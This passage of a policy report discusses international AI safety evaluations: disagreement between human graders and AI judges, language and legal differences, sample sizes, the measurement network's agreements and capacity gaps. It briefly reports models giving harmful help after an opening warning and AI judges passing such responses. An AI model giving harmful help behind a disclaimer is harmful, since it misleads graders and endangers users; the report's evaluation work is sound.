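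The Japanese team published the details for one set of 400 responses per model. For the first model, people found 81 responses unacceptable, and the AI judge flagged only 41 of them. For the same responses, a country that relied on the AI judge would have reported 10% as unacceptable, while one that relied on people would have reported 20%. A fixed correction wouldn't solve this, because people found twice as many unacceptable responses as the AI judge for one model and nearly three times as many for the other. Across the exercise, the most common reason for disagreement was that the AI judge accepted a response because it opened with a warning, even though it then gave the harmful help.

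The true disagreement may be larger, because the Japanese graders could see the AI judge's verdict before giving their own. In the third exercise, the organisers kept the AI verdicts on a separate sheet. Disagreement then ranged from 15% to 36% for one AI judge and from 23% to 41% for another, depending on the language. The tasks had also become harder to grade, because graders had to follow everything an agent did. Graders couldn't always agree among themselves, for example on whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

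Graders from different countries can also disagree about much the same answer. One prompt asked how a rogue agent had learned to disable copyright enforcement. The model gave similar answers in English and French, but only the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, so disagreement between graders accounts for at most a fifth.

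Laws sometimes differ between countries. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese responses with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would help to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Two countries that want to compare scores for copyright violations can either use the same prompts, some of which will test nothing in one of the countries, or write prompts to fit each country's law and accept that the two tests may not be equally hard.

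Small samples add to the problem. The third exercise's tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information had 156 tasks per language, and each model attempted each task once. The better model's average pass rate was 46%, and at that rate the typical random error in one language's result is about four percentage points. A five-point gap between Korean and French could therefore easily be due to chance.

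### What the institutes have agreed

The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK coordinates its work. China and India are not members, and the United States did not take part in the third exercise. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*, 2025).

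From the start, the members wanted to share methods but not to set common limits. In their *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), they agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many stakeholders, repeated regularly and reproducible. They also wrote that setting a risk tolerance in advance can help link a measured risk to a response. But each member remained free to weigh risks against benefits in its own way.

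By early 2026 the members had agreed on more specific points. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by the UK institute, lists eight. For example, evaluators should state what a test is for before they run it, describe it well enough for others to repeat it, estimate the uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. The members and the companies they talked to had not settled whether evaluations should use risk models, or how flexible a report template should be. The template matters because a fixed one would let an official compare a British and a Japanese report line by line.

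When the network met in Seoul later that year, it had completed its first guidance document, described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for independent evaluators and covers the choice of benchmarks, model settings, scoring criteria, ways to bring out a model's full ability, and record-keeping. It addresses most of the problems in the pilot. However, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published joint exercise after the one in July 2025, so there is no public evidence yet that two teams who follow the guidance get closer scores.

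A wider group has agreed on what researchers should work on. The first Singapore Consensus, in 2025, called for precise, repeatable measurement and quantitative risk assessment. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to the second, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). It calls for benchmarks that others can reproduce, safety tests in many languages, and evaluation reports that document the system under test. It also calls for uplift studies for biological and chemical weapons to come with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, and for "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control.

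The Singapore Consensus also explains why competitors might cooperate on measurement. Boeing and Airbus share safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry, and carefully defined risk thresholds could likewise benefit every AI company and government. Qiao and colleagues, whose report came out of Beijing, also want countries to coordinate evaluations so that they produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". The demand for common measurement therefore isn't only Western. But supporting a research agenda commits a company or government to very little. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus signed as individuals, and the document sets no thresholds.

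### What each regime collects

Governments collect different kinds of evidence. The EU has published what developers of the most capable models must evaluate and report, but each developer that signs the Code of Practice sets its own risk tiers. The G7 countries have a voluntary reporting framework in which developers all answer the same questions about how they manage risk, but the answers are mostly prose.

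China published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. The 2025 version proposed grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it is deployed. The United States has a voluntary framework for testing top models before release, but The Information reported that, as of early November 2026, the administration was refusing to disclose information about it.

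A model on sale in all these places could therefore have a company-defined tier in the EU, a set of written answers for the G7, a risk grade in China and an unpublished test result in the United States. Nobody could tell from these whether the four assessments agree. The American secrecy is probably the biggest problem, because so many of the leading models come from the United States and other governments can't check whether the US results meet any of the five conditions for comparison.

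In a post for the network, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be open about an evaluation's purpose and method but withhold dangerous datasets and successful ways to bypass safeguards. Under that principle, the United States could publish how it tests and grades models without publishing the test questions.

### Who gets to run the tests

Even with complete openness, most countries couldn't repeat the tests. The United Nations panel finds that computing power, evaluation expertise and data are concentrated where companies build AI. Most member states therefore depend on systems they can't build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local conditions.

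The joint exercises were supposed to share this capacity, and Adan and colleagues examined who did what. In every exercise, the institutes in charge ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya, the only African member, began by grading responses in Kiswahili. In the third exercise it also wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but according to the published reports, Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice the judges' mistakes had little control over them.

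Canada has no documented model runs in any of the exercises either, so poverty isn't the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues can't tell from the documents whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles or had no alternative.

Adan and colleagues also studied 12 evaluation projects that concerned Africa. All 12 depended on grants, credits or other resources that run out, so their teams couldn't count on being able to test the next model. Hardware isn't always the obstacle. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, needed only about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips for one study of speech recognition, and a foundation grant paid for it. A study led from Barcelona used fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, but no African institution designed it or analysed the results.

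In these cases, African researchers who led the design of an evaluation were only partially independent unless they also controlled the computing, data and funding. Adan and colleagues concede that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on this, is that every participant in a joint exercise should have direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the work.

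Governments seem to be more concerned about capacity than about common indicators. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, brought together delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office, lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

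- AI holds great promise if countries build capacity and don't just get access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them takes sustained investment.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The last point includes a call for "inclusive and interoperable approaches", which could cover common measurements, but none of the four mentions them.

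### The same number, different limits

People who want common indicators mainly want to check claims. If a developer tells every government that its safeguards block 95% of fraud requests, a Kenyan evaluator with the same method could repeat the test in Kiswahili and publish the result. Without a common method, the developer can answer that the evaluator measured something else. Common tests would also save money, because ten countries could share one thorough evaluation instead of paying for ten superficial ones.

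The argument against common measurements is that countries have different problems and accept different risks. If a few mostly rich countries write the standard test, a model can get an excellent score without being tested for East Africa's mobile-money scams. Adan and colleagues make a similar argument about the joint exercises, in which other institutions set the categories of harm for Kenya's own tasks.

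Differences between countries make a single list of harms and a single set of limits hard to justify, but they are much less of an obstacle to common methods. Countries set different speed limits, but their police still need radar guns that give the same reading for the same car. Similarly, two countries can agree on how many times to run each task, which settings to record and how to calculate the error, even if they use different tasks.

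Grading a response as "harmful" takes judgment, unlike measuring a physical quantity such as speed. Evaluators can partly address this by publishing the responses along with the grades, at least where the content isn't dangerous. A Canadian lawyer could then regrade the copyright answers under Canadian law without running the model again.

The United Nations panel could publish indicators in the same spirit and remain "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", as its mandate requires. In a hypothetical example, the panel reports that a model's safeguards block 92% of fraud requests in Kiswahili, as measured by a stated method. A government that requires 90% could let companies sell the model and a neighbour that requires 95% could refuse, with both accepting the panel's measurement. Climate scientists similarly estimate the damage at 1.5 °C and at 2 °C of warming, and governments chose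 which temperatures to write into the Paris Agreement.

Choosing what to measure is less neutral than choosing how to measure it. If the panel published a quarterly score for cyberattacks and nothing about the abuse of children, ministers would get regular updates only on cyberattacks. The panel could ask governments which harms to track and leave the method to its scientists. Where definitions differ, it could report the result under each, for instance 20% of responses unacceptable under a broad definition of harm and 10% under a narrow one.

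A government whose companies score badly may still call the choice of test political. The panel could answer this objection much better if it had published the method before anyone knew the scores. The institutes in the 2024 pilot discussed the same precaution.
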